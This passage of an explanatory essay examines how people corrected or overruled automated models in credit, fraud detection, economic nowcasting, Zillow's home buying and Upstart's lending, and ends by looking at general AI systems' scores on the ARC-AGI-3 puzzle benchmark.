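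On 30 November 2018, Credit2B gave about half of the suppliers, chosen at random, a new on-screen slider set to the recommended limit. These suppliers could move it up or down "to incorporate your expertise and private information". The other suppliers saw no change, and neither group knew about the experiment. Costello and colleagues then compared how the two groups' results changed, which removes any lasting differences between the groups.

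The suppliers with the slider departed 18% further from the model than the control group did. They moved credit between customers without lending more in total, making many small cuts and fewer large increases. Over the next two months, late payments in their portfolios fell by 13% more than in the control group, and fewer of their debts went to collection agencies.

All of the benefit came from customers the model knew little about, namely private companies with no social media accounts. For listed companies, and for private ones that used social media, the slider made no detectable difference. The slider made payment worse among customers with many competing suppliers. Orders from all customers grew much faster for suppliers with the slider, so these suppliers may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business, but the data on orders were not detailed enough to confirm this.

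Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the comparisons available for overlays or ratings, but the study has limits. Actual credit in the control group differed from the model's recommended limit by 62% on average, so that group was not simply following the model. The study counted a bill as in default once it was past due, often by less than a month. Costello and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance, and Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

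By contrast, *Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in car lending in which an algorithm made 10.2% more profit than human underwriters and had 6.8% fewer defaults. The underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on complicated ones, and they did worst where their own interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's. That experiment compared people with an algorithm, whereas the slider let people correct one.

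*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in loans to small businesses. Loan officers added more to the AI's recommendations when they had soft information, which is hard to document, and less when their interests differed from their employer's. Encouraging loan officers to question the AI's advice may also help. They made more accurate decisions when researchers did this in another field experiment, described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026).

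The slider experiment took place in a quiet winter, which limits what it can show about a crisis. Suppliers corrected the model's assessments of particular customers using what they had learned from dealing with them. One supplier might be too generous to a friendly customer and another too harsh on a rude one, but across thousands of customers such errors largely cancel. In April 2020, the main error in a lender's model concerned all borrowers at once. To correct it, the lender had to guess how long the lockdowns would last and whether Congress would keep sending money, and knowing individual customers didn't help with either guess. A wrong guess would have affected every loan in the portfolio. The suppliers also kept their total lending about the same, so the experiment did not test how far to move the total, which is the decision an overlay requires.

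Personal knowledge of borrowers may still have been more useful than usual for choosing between them. Breeden cites a study of US government-backed emergency loans in 2020, in which small banks that knew their customers got better results than online lenders with automated systems. Payment holidays hid which borrowers were in trouble, so a banker who had recently spoken to a business's owner could know something that wasn't in any credit file.

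## Fraud detection and economic forecasting in the 2020 pandemic

Lenders had to wait months or years to learn whether their pandemic default estimates were right. Fraud detectors and economic nowcasts work much faster. A fraud detector classifies a card payment within seconds. A nowcast estimates economic growth in the current quarter, and forecasters update it, often weekly, as new statistics come out. Staff who ran these models had more chances to notice problems, and they intervened in quite different ways.

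### How a detector scores a payment

A fraud detector compares each payment with the cardholder's habits. Suppose a customer usually spends $20 to $60 in shops near home and rarely buys online. A $900 order for a computer, placed at 2 a.m. on an unfamiliar website, departs from those habits in amount, time and place. The detector weights each departure by how strongly it was associated with fraud in past records, adds up the weights, and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold.

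During the lockdowns, many honest customers suddenly made purchases that did not fit their usual patterns. The card network Visa warned fraud managers that "almost all spending is out-of-pattern", so false alarms would inevitably spike. An interviewee on the trade site The Paypers said that a new or long-unused account, once a warning sign of fraud, was now just as likely to belong to an honest buyer.

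Bayes' rule shows what this does to a warning sign:

odds of fraud given the sign = odds before × (share of frauds with the sign ÷ share of honest orders with the sign)

Suppose 20% of fraudulent orders and 2% of honest ones come from new accounts. A new account then multiplies the odds of fraud by ten. If a lockdown raises the share of honest orders from new accounts to 20%, a new account no longer changes the odds, but a detector fitted on the old records still multiplies them by ten. This is called concept drift, and *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) attributes the poor performance of fraud models that aren't updated to it.

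### A fixed threshold before and after lockdown

As an invented example, suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, of which 0.1% are fraudulent. Its detector's scores average 0 for honest payments and 3 for fraudulent ones, and within each group they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The detector flags any payment that scores above 3. During the lockdown, honest customers change their habits, which raises their average score to 1, and the fraud rate doubles to 0.2%.

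| Situation | Threshold | Frauds | Frauds caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before lockdown | 3 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,349 | 27% |
| Lockdown, same threshold | 3 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 22,705 | 4% |
| Lockdown, higher threshold | 4 | 2,000 | 317 | 1,347 | 19% |

If the threshold stays the same, false alarms rise seventeenfold. Analysts who used to check about 1,850 alarms a day now have almost 24,000 to check, and most of the people they call are honest.

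Raising the threshold to 4 brings false alarms back to their old level, but the bank misses 683 more frauds a day. If each missed fraud costs the bank $200, the change costs about $137,000 a day and spares about 21,400 honest customers a false alarm. The change is worth making only if a false alarm costs the bank more than about $6.40 in staff time and lost business.

That calculation assumes that frauds still look as unusual as they did before the lockdown. If fraudsters imitate lockdown shopping and their average score falls from 3 to 2, the higher threshold catches only about 46 of the 2,000 frauds. Subtracting 1 from every score to allow for the lockdown would not help, because it has the same effect as raising the threshold by 1. To do better, the bank needs new information that distinguishes unusual but honest purchases from fraud.

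### Measured losses and reported cases

Most of the evidence that this happened in 2020 is anecdotal. Neither Visa nor the person The Paypers interviewed gave error rates. Central Banking's *Covid-19 frazzles AI fraud systems* reports that banks saw a sharp rise in fraud while machine-learning detectors produced false alarms, but this is also trade press reporting, not a measurement. The Bank of England's survey did not report results for fraud models separately.

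The best measurements come from Thimonier, Popineau and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Anomaly Detection Methods for Fraud Detection*. They trained a standard classifier, LightGBM, on three quarters of the 2018 online card payments from a large French bank in each of two countries. They tested it on the rest of the 2018 payments and on payments from 2020 and 2021. In each test, they set the threshold so that the number of alarms equalled the number of actual frauds. In the smaller country, about 22% of the alarms were correct in 2018, but only 0.7% were correct in 2020 and 2021.

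This collapse happened because the detector had become much worse at ranking payments by risk, which no change of threshold can fix. A badly placed threshold can't explain the collapse, because the researchers reset the threshold for each period.

However, the pandemic was probably only part of the cause. The researchers had merged two independent datasets, one ending in 2019 and the other starting in 2020, so differences in how they were compiled could look like changes in behaviour. Fraudsters also had two years to adapt to a model that nobody had refitted, whereas a bank would normally update its detector. The results also don't show how confident the model was, so they are evidence of a large loss of accuracy but not of confident error.

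Thimonier and colleagues also tested anomaly detectors, which learn only what legitimate payments look like and flag anything else. In theory, these work well when fraudsters change their methods and honest customers don't, but in the pandemic both changed. The anomaly detectors lost less accuracy than LightGBM, but LightGBM was still the better detector overall.

The best documented case of harm to customers involves a much cruder tool. Bank of America paid unemployment benefits onto prepaid cards for 12 US states. CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022), from the US consumer finance regulator, describes how the bank handled cardholders' claims that they had not made a payment. Until September 2020, staff might compare the payment's location with the cardholder's home, check cash machine footage or contact the cardholder. Claims surged that summer, and on 28 September the bank replaced these checks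 with an automated filter. If a claim met any of three indicators, the bank rejected it and froze the account, which cut the cardholder off from their benefits.

The bank relied on the filter alone for claims from more than 100,000 cardholders. According to the regulator, the bank wrongly rejected the claims of tens of thousands of people in California. It also applied the filter to old cases and took back money it had already refunded on more than 11,000 claims. In an internal presentation that September, the bank acknowledged that finding fraud properly would require a detailed review of each account, which the volume made "unmanageable". The bank accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings, and federal regulators fined it $225 million.

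That same summer, a second bank, in Minneapolis, widened its criteria for freezing benefit cards. JD Supra's *CFPB Orders National Bank to Pay Nearly $21 Million For Alleged Misconduct* reports that the bank allegedly froze tens of thousands of accounts. Like the first bank, it neither admitted nor denied the allegation.

Neither case shows an old model failing on new data. Bank of America built its filter during the crisis, and the harm came from removing the people who could have corrected it. But the bank did face real fraud, and paying every claim would have rewarded criminals. The CFPB says that thieves stole the identities of eligible cardholders, and that a significant number of criminals who had obtained benefits filed false claims to get more.

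### One observation far outside the sample

Americans filed 3,283,000 new claims for unemployment benefits in the week ending 21 March 2020, up from 282,000 the week before, according to the Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims*. That was more than four times the previous record of 695,000, set in October 1982, in some 2,700 weeks of data going back to 1967.

Some economists anticipated the surge in jobless claims even though nothing in the past figures pointed to it. Bloomberg News' *U.S. Jobless Claims Surged to Record 3.28 Million Last Week* (2020) reports that economists' projections for the week ranged as high as 4.4 million. The economists presumably drew on news of the closures, which a model based only on past claims could not use.

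Once such a figure is in the data, it can also spoil the model's later forecasts. An ordinary regression chooses the line that makes the sum of squared errors as small as possible, so an error 70 times the usual size counts 4,900 times as much. Suppose a forecaster predicts next month's change in some indicator (y) from this month's change (x), using a line through zero. The best slope is:

b = Σxy / Σx²

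Suppose 100 ordinary months give Σx² = 100 and Σxy = 50, so that b = 0.5. The next month is extreme, with x = 70 and, because the indicator rebounds, y = −35. The new slope is (50 − 2,450)/(100 + 4,900) = −0.48, so one pair out of 101 has reversed the sign of the relation. The new line fits the ordinary months much worse, adding 96 to their squared errors, but it cuts the squared error on the extreme pair from 4,900 to about 2. The regression minimizes the sum of squared errors, so it produces the new line despite the worse fit to the other 100 months.

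### Keeping the extreme months but trusting them less

Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, propose a remedy for vector autoregressions, a common kind of forecasting model that predicts several economic series from their own and each other's past values. Their version is:

yₜ = C + B₁yₜ₋₁ + … + Bₚyₜ₋ₚ + sₜεₜ

Here yₜ holds this month's values of all the series, C and the B's are the constants and weights to estimate, and εₜ is the part that past values don't explain. The addition, sₜ, measures how large the month's shocks were compared with normal. It equals 1 before March 2020, takes separate values for March, April and May, and then shrinks back towards 1. Dividing both sides by sₜ gives an ordinary regression in which months with large shocks count for less.

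In the slope example, dividing the extreme pair by 70 gives x = 1 and y = −0.5. The slope becomes 49.5/101 = 0.49, almost the same as before the pandemic.

Lenza and Primiceri fitted the model to US unemployment, employment, consumption and prices from December 1988 to May 2020. They estimated that the shocks in March, April and May 2020 were about 17, 70 and 20 times their normal size. The model's predicted responses to a rise in unemployment exploded when they treated those three months as ordinary data, but were similar to those from their own method when they left the months out.

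Leaving out the pandemic data did more harm to the forecasts. A model estimated without those data treats June's shocks as normal in size, so its ranges for the following months are too narrow. Lenza and Primiceri assumed that the excess over the normal shock size would shrink by about 20% a month, which makes the typical shock about 16 times its normal size in June and five times in December. They wrote in their 2020 paper that dropping the data "vastly underestimates uncertainty", but in the published version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), they wrote only that it "may" do so.

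The remedy depends on human judgement in two places. The economists specified in the model that something exceptional began in March 2020. They note that a model estimating from past data how much volatility can change would have had difficulty with a jump this large. They also chose the 20% rate themselves, because it could not be estimated from data ending in May.

According to *Pandemic Priors*, Schorfheide and Song suggested excluding data from March to June 2020, after finding that forecasts made once the extreme months had passed were about as good as those from before the pandemic. *Pandemic Priors* itself uses the data to choose how much of the pandemic signal to discount, and the best setting in its example ignores most but not all of it. Economists were still dealing with the problem in 2025, when *Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap* adapted Lenza and Primiceri's method to handle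 the data from 2020 and 2021.

### The nowcast that the New York Fed switched off

The New York Fed began publishing its Staff Nowcast in April 2016. The model assumes that a few hidden factors drive many economic series at once. When a new statistic comes out, the model compares it with its own prediction and revises its estimate of economic growth:

revision = weight × (published figure − predicted figure)

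If a model lowers its growth forecast by 0.3 percentage points for every 100,000 jobs below the predicted number, a shortfall of 20 million jobs lowers the forecast by 60 points. The 0.3-point weight is based on data from ordinary times, and the formula doesn't limit the size of the adjustment.

The staff did not intervene in this process even when they knew it was misleading. The New York Fed's *Nowcasting Report* (2017), published after Hurricane Harvey, warned that the model was probably exaggerating the damage because it was fully automated and nobody corrected it.

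By late July 2020, the New York Fed's nowcast greatly underestimated the second-quarter fall in US GDP. *NY Fed's GDP Nowcast for Q2 2020 falls to -35.5%* (Sengezer, 2020) reported the nowcast for 29 May. By 24 July it had moved to −14.3%, according to *Q2 GDP Forecasts* (Calculated Risk, 2020), a post on an economics blog. A few days later, *Gross Domestic Product, 2nd Quarter 2020 (Advance Estimate) and Annual Update* (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2020) put the fall at 32.9%. These are annual rates, which show what would happen if the quarter's change continued for a year. Over the three months, the economy shrank by about 9.5%, whereas the July nowcast implied a fall of 3.8%.

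The table also includes third-quarter estimates from *Q3 GDP Forecasts* (Calculated Risk, 2020) and results from a later, redesigned New York model that its builders ran on the data available at the time.

| Quarter of 2020 | New York Fed, original model | Atlanta Fed | New York Fed, redesigned model | First official figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | −14.3% (24 July) | −34.7% (17 July) | −36.6% (final estimate) | −32.9% |
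| Third | +14.3% (18 September) | +32.0% (17 September) | about +25% (September) | +33.1% |

The Atlanta and New York models both used public statistics to estimate the same number, yet their estimates were around 20 points apart in each quarter. Axios (2020) attributed the third-quarter gap to the New York model giving more weight to foreign trade and less to business surveys. These gaps count against the claim that similar models fail together. Unprecedented data also did not make every model fail, since Atlanta's estimates came within two points of the actual figure both times.

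The New York Fed nevertheless kept publishing its nowcast for another year. It suspended the nowcast on 3 September 2021, citing the uncertainty of the pandemic and the resulting volatility in the data, according to the notice quoted in investingLive's *New York Fed suspends GDP Nowcast model* (2021). The site guessed that the bank wanted to avoid publishing a much lower figure than the previous week's 3.8%, but offered no evidence.

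The nowcast returned on 8 September 2023. *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023) describes the changes. The new model lets the normal size of shocks vary over time and can treat a single surprise as an outlier two to five times the usual size, so an extreme figure moves its other estimates less. It has an extra "COVID" factor that operates only from March to September 2020. It is estimated on all the data since 1985, whereas the old model used the latest 15 years, and it gives a range around each estimate.

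The redesigned model still had considerable difficulty in the reconstruction. When the April job figures came out in early May 2020, its estimate for the second quarter fell to −143.1%. An annual growth rate can't go below −100%, which would mean that all production had stopped. The model's 68% range was only 6.5 points wide after its April update and narrowed to 2.8 by the end of the quarter. The final estimate of −36.6% missed the first official figure by 3.7 points. In the third quarter, the final range was 2.7 points wide and the estimate missed by 8.2.

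Almuzara and colleagues consider the model flexible and effective in this period, and it came closer than the original model in both quarters. But its ranges were far too narrow, making this one of the clearest confident errors in the financial record. The error occurred even though the model included a factor designed with hindsight, since nobody in April 2020 knew that the factor should switch off in September.

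Later results are also a reason to keep expectations of the new model modest. On the day before each official release, its typical error (root mean squared error) was about 1.1 percentage points from 2006 to 2019, compared with 1.2 for the old model. From the end of 2020 to early 2023, the new model's error was 2.8 points. For the first quarter of 2022, it estimated growth of 4.1%, but the first official figure was −1.4%.

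### How staff could tell whether an override worked

Moving a fraud threshold changes which payments the bank flags, but not how the model ranks them. Staff can correct a bad threshold quickly, because customers answer a query about a blocked payment within minutes or hours, and victims report missed frauds over the following days and weeks. A bank can try a threshold of 3.5 for a day and count the complaints. But this feedback arrives only after the damage has begun. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) notes that researchers mostly diagnose drift from a rise in the detector's error rate.

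Bank of America had this kind of feedback available but made it hard to receive by telling most Californians with frozen accounts to prove their identity to the state's unemployment office. That August, the office had been answering and resolving only 1% of its calls. The bank would have had trouble telling a wrongly rejected claimant who could not get through from a fraudster who had given up.

Discounting extreme data, as Lenza and Primiceri did, changes what a model learns and the width of its later forecast ranges. Like an overlay on a bank's loan-loss estimates, it requires someone to judge how unusual the present is. New monthly figures could soon show whether the shocks were shrinking by roughly 20% a month, but Lenza and Primiceri thought it would take much longer to learn whether the shocks were spreading through the economy in the usual way.

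Switching a model off avoids its errors but also loses whatever it still gets right. For the nowcast, that loss was probably small, because readers could use the Atlanta Fed's estimate instead. The benefit may have been small too. Sengezer reported that the −35.5% figure had virtually no effect on markets, so a bad nowcast may not have misled many investors.

The New York Fed's staff could see within weeks how well the model had predicted each new statistic, but official growth figures came only once a quarter, about a month after it ended, and then changed. The estimate for the second quarter of 2020 went from −32.9% in July to −31.4% by the end of September. During the two-year suspension, the government published first estimates for eight quarters, fewer outcomes than a large fraud team sees in an hour. Almuzara and colleagues compare the old and new models' errors only up to the end of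 2019, so their results can't show whether readers were better off without the old model during the suspension.

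## Zillow's home buying and Upstart's lending

A bad nowcast may do little harm, because people can consult another forecast before they act. Two American companies used machine-learning forecasts to commit money much more directly. Zillow, a property website, used its price estimates to buy thousands of houses and lost hundreds of millions of dollars on them in 2021. Upstart, an online lending company, uses a model to approve and price loans that banks and investors mostly fund. Some of those loans did worse than planned after pandemic support ended, and in 2025 the model may have turned down too many good borrowers.

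### From a price estimate to a cash offer

Zillow's website had long displayed a "Zestimate", an estimated value, for tens of millions of US homes. In 2018 the company started a business, Zillow Offers, to buy homes itself. Claims Journal's *Zillow’s Price Estimates Are Now Cash Offers in Homebuying Push* (2021) reports that Zillow invited the owners of more than 500,000 homes in 20 markets to sell for their Zestimate. If an owner accepted, Zillow sent an inspector to check its information, paid cash, made light repairs and put the house up for sale.

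Zillow therefore needed to predict what a house would sell for after repairs, up to six months later. Suppose a house would sell for $400,000 today and local prices have been rising 1.5% a month. If that continues, the house will sell for about $437,000 in six months. If growth slows to 0.3% a month, it will sell for about $407,000. A buyer who counted on the first figure will pay about $30,000 too much, even if the estimate of today's value was right.

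US house prices had soared during the pandemic, but their growth was slowing by autumn 2021. Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). In October it stopped signing new contracts for the rest of the year and blamed a backlog of renovations, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). Two weeks later it closed its home-buying business.

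Zillow Group (2021) announced the closure on 2 November, along with a write-down of about $304 million on homes it had bought for more than it now expected to sell them for. That averages about $31,000 for each house bought in the quarter. Zillow planned to sell about 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, so it had overpaid by very roughly 8%. The home-buying unit lost $422 million before tax that quarter, and Zillow cut about 25% of its workforce.

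The company expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had not yet bought. It had presumably agreed to buy them before the October pause, which only stopped the model's new offers.

Rich Barton, the chief executive, said that the unpredictability of house prices "far exceeds what we anticipated". His statement amounts to an admission that Zillow had expected much smaller errors, so this is at least a mild case of confident error. An 8% miss on a house price is not remarkable in itself, though, and the announcement gives no odds to show how unlikely Zillow had thought it.

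### Why sellers take the offers that are too high

A company that buys homes can lose money even if its price forecast errors average zero, because sellers can refuse its offers. Mind Matters (2021) explains that owners know their homes and can talk to local estate agents, so they may well accept an offer that is too high but are more likely to sell through an agent if it is too low.

Suppose an algorithm values 300 houses that are each worth $400,000. It is $20,000 too low on 100 of them, exactly right on 100 and $20,000 too high on 100. Owners accept 20% of the low offers, 50% of the accurate ones and 80% of the high ones, so the company buys 150 houses. Its average overpayment is:

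(20 × −$20,000 + 50 × $0 + 80 × $20,000) / 150 = $8,000

The company can charge a fee to cover this, or it can lower every offer and buy fewer houses. The table shows what happens if it changes all 300 offers by the same amount, assuming owners accept 5% of offers that are $40,000 too low and 95% of offers that are $40,000 too high.

| Change to every offer | Share accepted | Average overpayment | Total overpayment |
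|---|---|---|---|
| −$20,000 | 25% | −$8,000 | −$0.6 million |
| None | 50% | $8,000 | $1.2 million |
| +$20,000 | 75% | $24,000 | $5.4 million |

Raising the offers by $20,000 gets the company half as many houses again, but its total overpayment is 4.5 times as large.

An ordinary backtest would not reveal this problem. If the company compared its estimates with the prices of all houses sold in a city, it would find an average error of zero, because that sample includes houses whose owners would have refused its offers. The houses it buys are a different group, because they come only from owners who accepted.

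The share of owners who accept the company's offers gives an earlier warning than resale prices do, since the company knows it within days or weeks. A sharp rise suggests that the offers have become generous compared with what owners could get elsewhere. This may be because the forecast has drifted, the market has turned, or managers have decided to pay more.

### Pressure to buy faster

Zillow's chief financial officer, Allen Parker, told analysts, "We made a decision that we needed to increase our acquisition pace." The Real Deal (2021) reports that the company's pricing model was failing to keep up at the time.

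Inman (2021), citing Business Insider's interviews with unnamed employees, reports that staff called the growth drive "Project Ketchup" because Zillow wanted to catch up with its rival Opendoor. One employee in southern California said that Zillow was buying 74% of the homes whose owners asked for an offer, when executives had wanted 50% to 60%. "No one pumped the brakes", the employee said. A rate that far above target is consistent with offers being too high, but the figure comes from one person and doesn't show why they were too high.

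Other press accounts at the time, also from unnamed insiders, said managers had added money to the algorithm's offers and limited pricing analysts' power to challenge them. Zillow mentioned neither practice in its announcement. If the accounts are right, managers made the losses worse by raising the offers and by making it harder for analysts to object. Rating agencies had made similar upward adjustments under commercial pressure.

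Outside evidence suggests that Zillow overpaid for homes, but the evidence is rough. Fortune (2021) describes a Bank of America study of more than 300 homes that Zillow had bought and was trying to sell. In Austin, Zillow's purchase prices implied that the homes had gained 27% a year since their previous sale, while the local market had gained 6% a year over five years. But a house last sold just before the boom would show a high annual gain even at a fair price, and renovations by previous owners may explain some of the difference.

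Some rivals gave people a larger part in pricing. Orchard, which lends against the value of a customer's old home, told The Real Deal that its automated system did about 70% of the valuation work and that staff stepped in when there were too few comparable sales. Opendoor's margins in Phoenix also shrank that year, but it kept selling houses there for more than it had paid. Not every company in the same business and market failed, which suggests that Zillow's own decisions mattered a good deal.

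### How Upstart turns a default estimate into an interest rate

Upstart earns fees by arranging loans, mainly personal ones. Upstart (2020) told the US consumer finance regulator that its model sets the interest rate and the most an applicant can borrow, within each lender's rules. If the rate needed to cover the applicant's risk is above the lender's maximum, the applicant gets no loan.

A simplified one-year loan shows how this works. Suppose investors want an 8% return and recover nothing after a default. If the probability of default is p, the interest rate r must satisfy:

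(1 − p)(1 + r) = 1.08

The table compares a normal economy with one in which every borrower is 50% more likely to default. The lender's maximum rate is 36%.

| Probability of default in a normal economy | Rate in a normal economy | Rate when defaults are 50% higher |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 12.5% | 14.9% |
| 10% | 20.0% | 27.1% |
| 15% | 27.1% | 39.4%, so no loan |

The safest borrower pays a slightly higher interest rate in the bad economy, and the riskiest gets no loan. If the model wrongly assumes a normal economy, the middle borrower pays 20% but has a 15% chance of default, and investors earn 0.85 × 1.20 − 1 = 2% instead of 8%. The model can make this mistake even if it ranks the three borrowers perfectly.

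### The loans of 2021 and 2022

Upstart's borrowers went through a change of this kind. Co-founder Paul Gu recalled on an Upstart podcast that every type of borrower was repaying better than expected in mid-2021, but almost every type was doing worse than expected a year later. S&P Global (2022) reported that a Wedbush Securities analyst downgraded Upstart's shares in March 2022 because pools of its 2021 loans seemed to be deteriorating faster than earlier ones.

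Dave Girouard, then Upstart's chief executive, gave the company's side that August in *Update on Upstart's Credit Performance and Funding Model* (Girouard, 2022). He grouped loans made from 2018 to 2021 by quarter. Upstart expected all the groups of loans that banks had kept to meet or beat their target returns. Among the riskier loans sold to investors, it expected 12 groups to beat the target and five to miss it, which makes 17 groups, although four years have only 16 quarters. Someone who had invested the same amount in each quarter's loans could expect to earn 9.8% a year, against a target of about 8%.

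These projections came from Upstart, which had an interest in the answer. Girouard's average weights each of the four years equally, but most of the money went into the later loans. FT Partners' *UPST Company Profile* shows $11.8 billion of loans in 2021, more than three times the figure for 2020. If the later loans did worst, the equal weighting makes the loans as a whole look better than they were.

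Girouard's figures stop at the end of 2021, so the evidence on the 2022 loans is less direct. Upstart's later measure of the economy's effect on defaults rose above normal in February 2022 and peaked at 68% above normal in January 2024 (Upstart, 2026). Borrowers who took out loans in early 2022 probably faced much worse conditions than the model had assumed. Later loans may have done better, since by August Upstart was pricing for a slowing economy and higher unemployment.

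Girouard argued that the model had never been more accurate, because it separated good borrowers from bad ones five times as precisely as the FICO credit score. That may well be true of how the model ranked borrowers, but the investors' trouble came from the overall level of defaults. Girouard accepted that the model could not reliably predict major economic events or policy changes.

Some of the banks and investors funding the loans then made their own override by pausing or reducing their lending. Girouard attributed this to fear of losses at a time when he saw unusually good opportunities. Loan volume fell slightly to $11.2 billion in 2022, and FT Partners estimated $5.4 billion for 2023. The funders' caution looks reasonable because default risk did not peak until January 2024. But loans priced for those conditions could still have been profitable, and nobody can observe how the loans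 that were never made would have performed.

### An index for the state of the economy

Upstart launched the Upstart Macro Index in March 2023 to separate the economy's effect on defaults from that of the borrowers themselves (Upstart, 2023). Gu explained on the podcast that a reference model predicts how a given set of borrowers would do if conditions never changed. Upstart then compares actual losses with that prediction. If the model predicts 1,000 defaults for a group of loans and the group is on course for 1,250, the index is 1.25. The index resembles the calendar-date term, H, in Breeden's method for handling the pandemic years.

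A default typically comes three to five months after the first missed payment. Upstart (2026) explains that its models estimate how likely a borrower is to move from each stage of lateness to the next, so it can use recent missed payments to estimate current economic conditions. It then adjusts the expected losses on new loans to match those conditions, which affects interest rates and approvals.

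The index measures the present and is not a forecast. Gu gave the example of loans priced for an index of 2.0. If the actual figure is 1.8, defaults are 10% lower than planned, even though 1.8 is historically high. Loans priced for 1.2 would have 50% more defaults than planned at the same reading.

### The overreaction of 2025

In the third quarter of 2025, Upstart received more than 2 million applications, over 30% more than in the previous quarter. But the share that became loans fell from 23.9% to 20.6%. American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* reports lending of about $2.9 billion, below the $3.3 billion analysts had expected.

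In Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), executives explained the shortfall. The macro index had risen by almost 0.2 points before falling back, and the model had responded with fewer approvals, higher rates and smaller loans. Girouard said the model was "maybe overreacting", but that this was better than reacting too little. Gu blamed part of the response on sampling error. If a group of borrowers normally misses 100 payments a month, chance alone will often make it 90 or 110, and a model built to respond quickly to changes in small groups will sometimes respond to this random variation.

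A simple updating rule (not Upstart's own) shows why this is hard to avoid:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (latest reading − old estimate)

If the reading jumps from 1.0 to 1.5, a fast model with k = 0.8 raises its estimate to 1.4, while a slow one with k = 0.2 raises it only to 1.1. The slow model will make badly priced loans for months if a downturn has begun, and the fast model will refuse good borrowers if the jump was noise. The first month's reading is the same in both cases, so changing k only reduces one error by increasing the other. Better measurement can reduce both, and Gu said new techniques would cut the measurement error by about half.

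Shareholders have sued Upstart alleging each kind of error. The Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse (2022) summarises a May 2022 complaint alleging that the company's model could not adequately account for factors such as interest rates. Bloomberg Government's *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks* (2026) describes an April 2026 suit alleging that the newer Model 22 overreacted to negative economic signals.

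It is also uncertain whether the new version itself was at fault. The *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026) claims that executives blamed Model 22 on the earnings call. But in his explanation on the call, Gu discussed how Upstart calibrates its models to the economy, and he said the models were better than ever at telling borrowers apart.

Upstart lent $4.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 44% more than a year earlier, but Gu, by then chief executive, warned that the economy was putting pressure on the near-term outlook (Upstart, 2026). Lending fell from $53.1 million a day in September to $48.1 million in October and $47.8 million in November. The macro index rose from 1.49 to 1.53 in early November and was back at 1.49 on 3 December (Upstart, 2026). The fall in lending may be partly seasonal, since Upstart's finance chief had called the fourth-quarter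 holidays a mild headwind the year before.

By then, the index had been above its "normal" level of 1.0 for almost five years. Either borrowers had faced unusually bad conditions all that time, or Upstart had taken its baseline from unusually good years.

### What each company could learn, and who could overrule the model

Upstart gets feedback on its predictions much faster than Zillow did. In late 2025 it was receiving about 105,000 repayments a day, whereas Zillow had to renovate and sell a house to learn what it was worth. But all of a day's repayments come from the same economy, so they give a precise picture of current conditions but very little information about next year's.

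When an owner refused Zillow's offer and sold to someone else, the price often became public, so Zillow could check its low offers as well as its high ones. But Upstart can't observe how a loan it refused would have turned out. Upstart (2026) reports that loans from eight recent quarters returned an average of 7.09 percentage points more than US government bonds. A well-calibrated model would produce strong returns, but so would one that turned away too many good borrowers.

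Both companies had reasons to want volume. Zillow was chasing a rival, and its executives sped up purchases. Upstart earns fees on each loan, but Girouard told analysts in 2025 that "we don't overrule the model", and the company accepted fee income about 6% below its plan. That policy protects lenders from a sales manager who wants more approvals, but it also means nobody loosens the model by hand when it is too strict. Upstart's engineers instead changed the calibration method, and that change affects only later decisions.

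The 2025 error did little harm to Upstart, which still made a profit of about $32 million that quarter, but more to applicants who were refused or paid more because of noise in the data. Faster adaptation seems to have replaced large losses for investors with smaller losses of business, but it can only improve new loans. Someone who borrowed last month keeps the same interest rate even if the index has since changed, just as Zillow had to complete purchases it had already agreed to.

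## How current AI models handle unfamiliar tasks

Zillow and Upstart each built a model for one job, so their staff could at least list the ways conditions might change. But people give general-purpose AI systems tasks that no developer foresaw. Whether this leads to confident errors depends on how well a system performs on unfamiliar tasks and whether its stated confidence drops when it performs badly. Researchers mostly measure performance and confidence separately, and the results are much better for performance.

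### Learning a game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games with no stated rules or goal. Players have to try actions, see what changes, work out what counts as winning and plan how to get there. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, describes them as a test of whether systems can adapt to "unknown unknowns" without earlier exposure. People with no preparation solved all 135 games, according to *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder.

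The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with a person:

score on a level = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If a person needs 10 actions, a system that needs 20 scores 25% and one that needs 50 scores 4%. A very low score can therefore mean either that a system never finished or that it finished but wasted many actions.

When the ARC Prize Foundation released the ARC-AGI-3 games in March 2026, the highest score by a leading model was 0.37%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to The Decoder. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* lists later scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

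### Why Astra has two scores

Astra also scored 99.9%, and that score was more widely reported. The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that passes information between the model and the game. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

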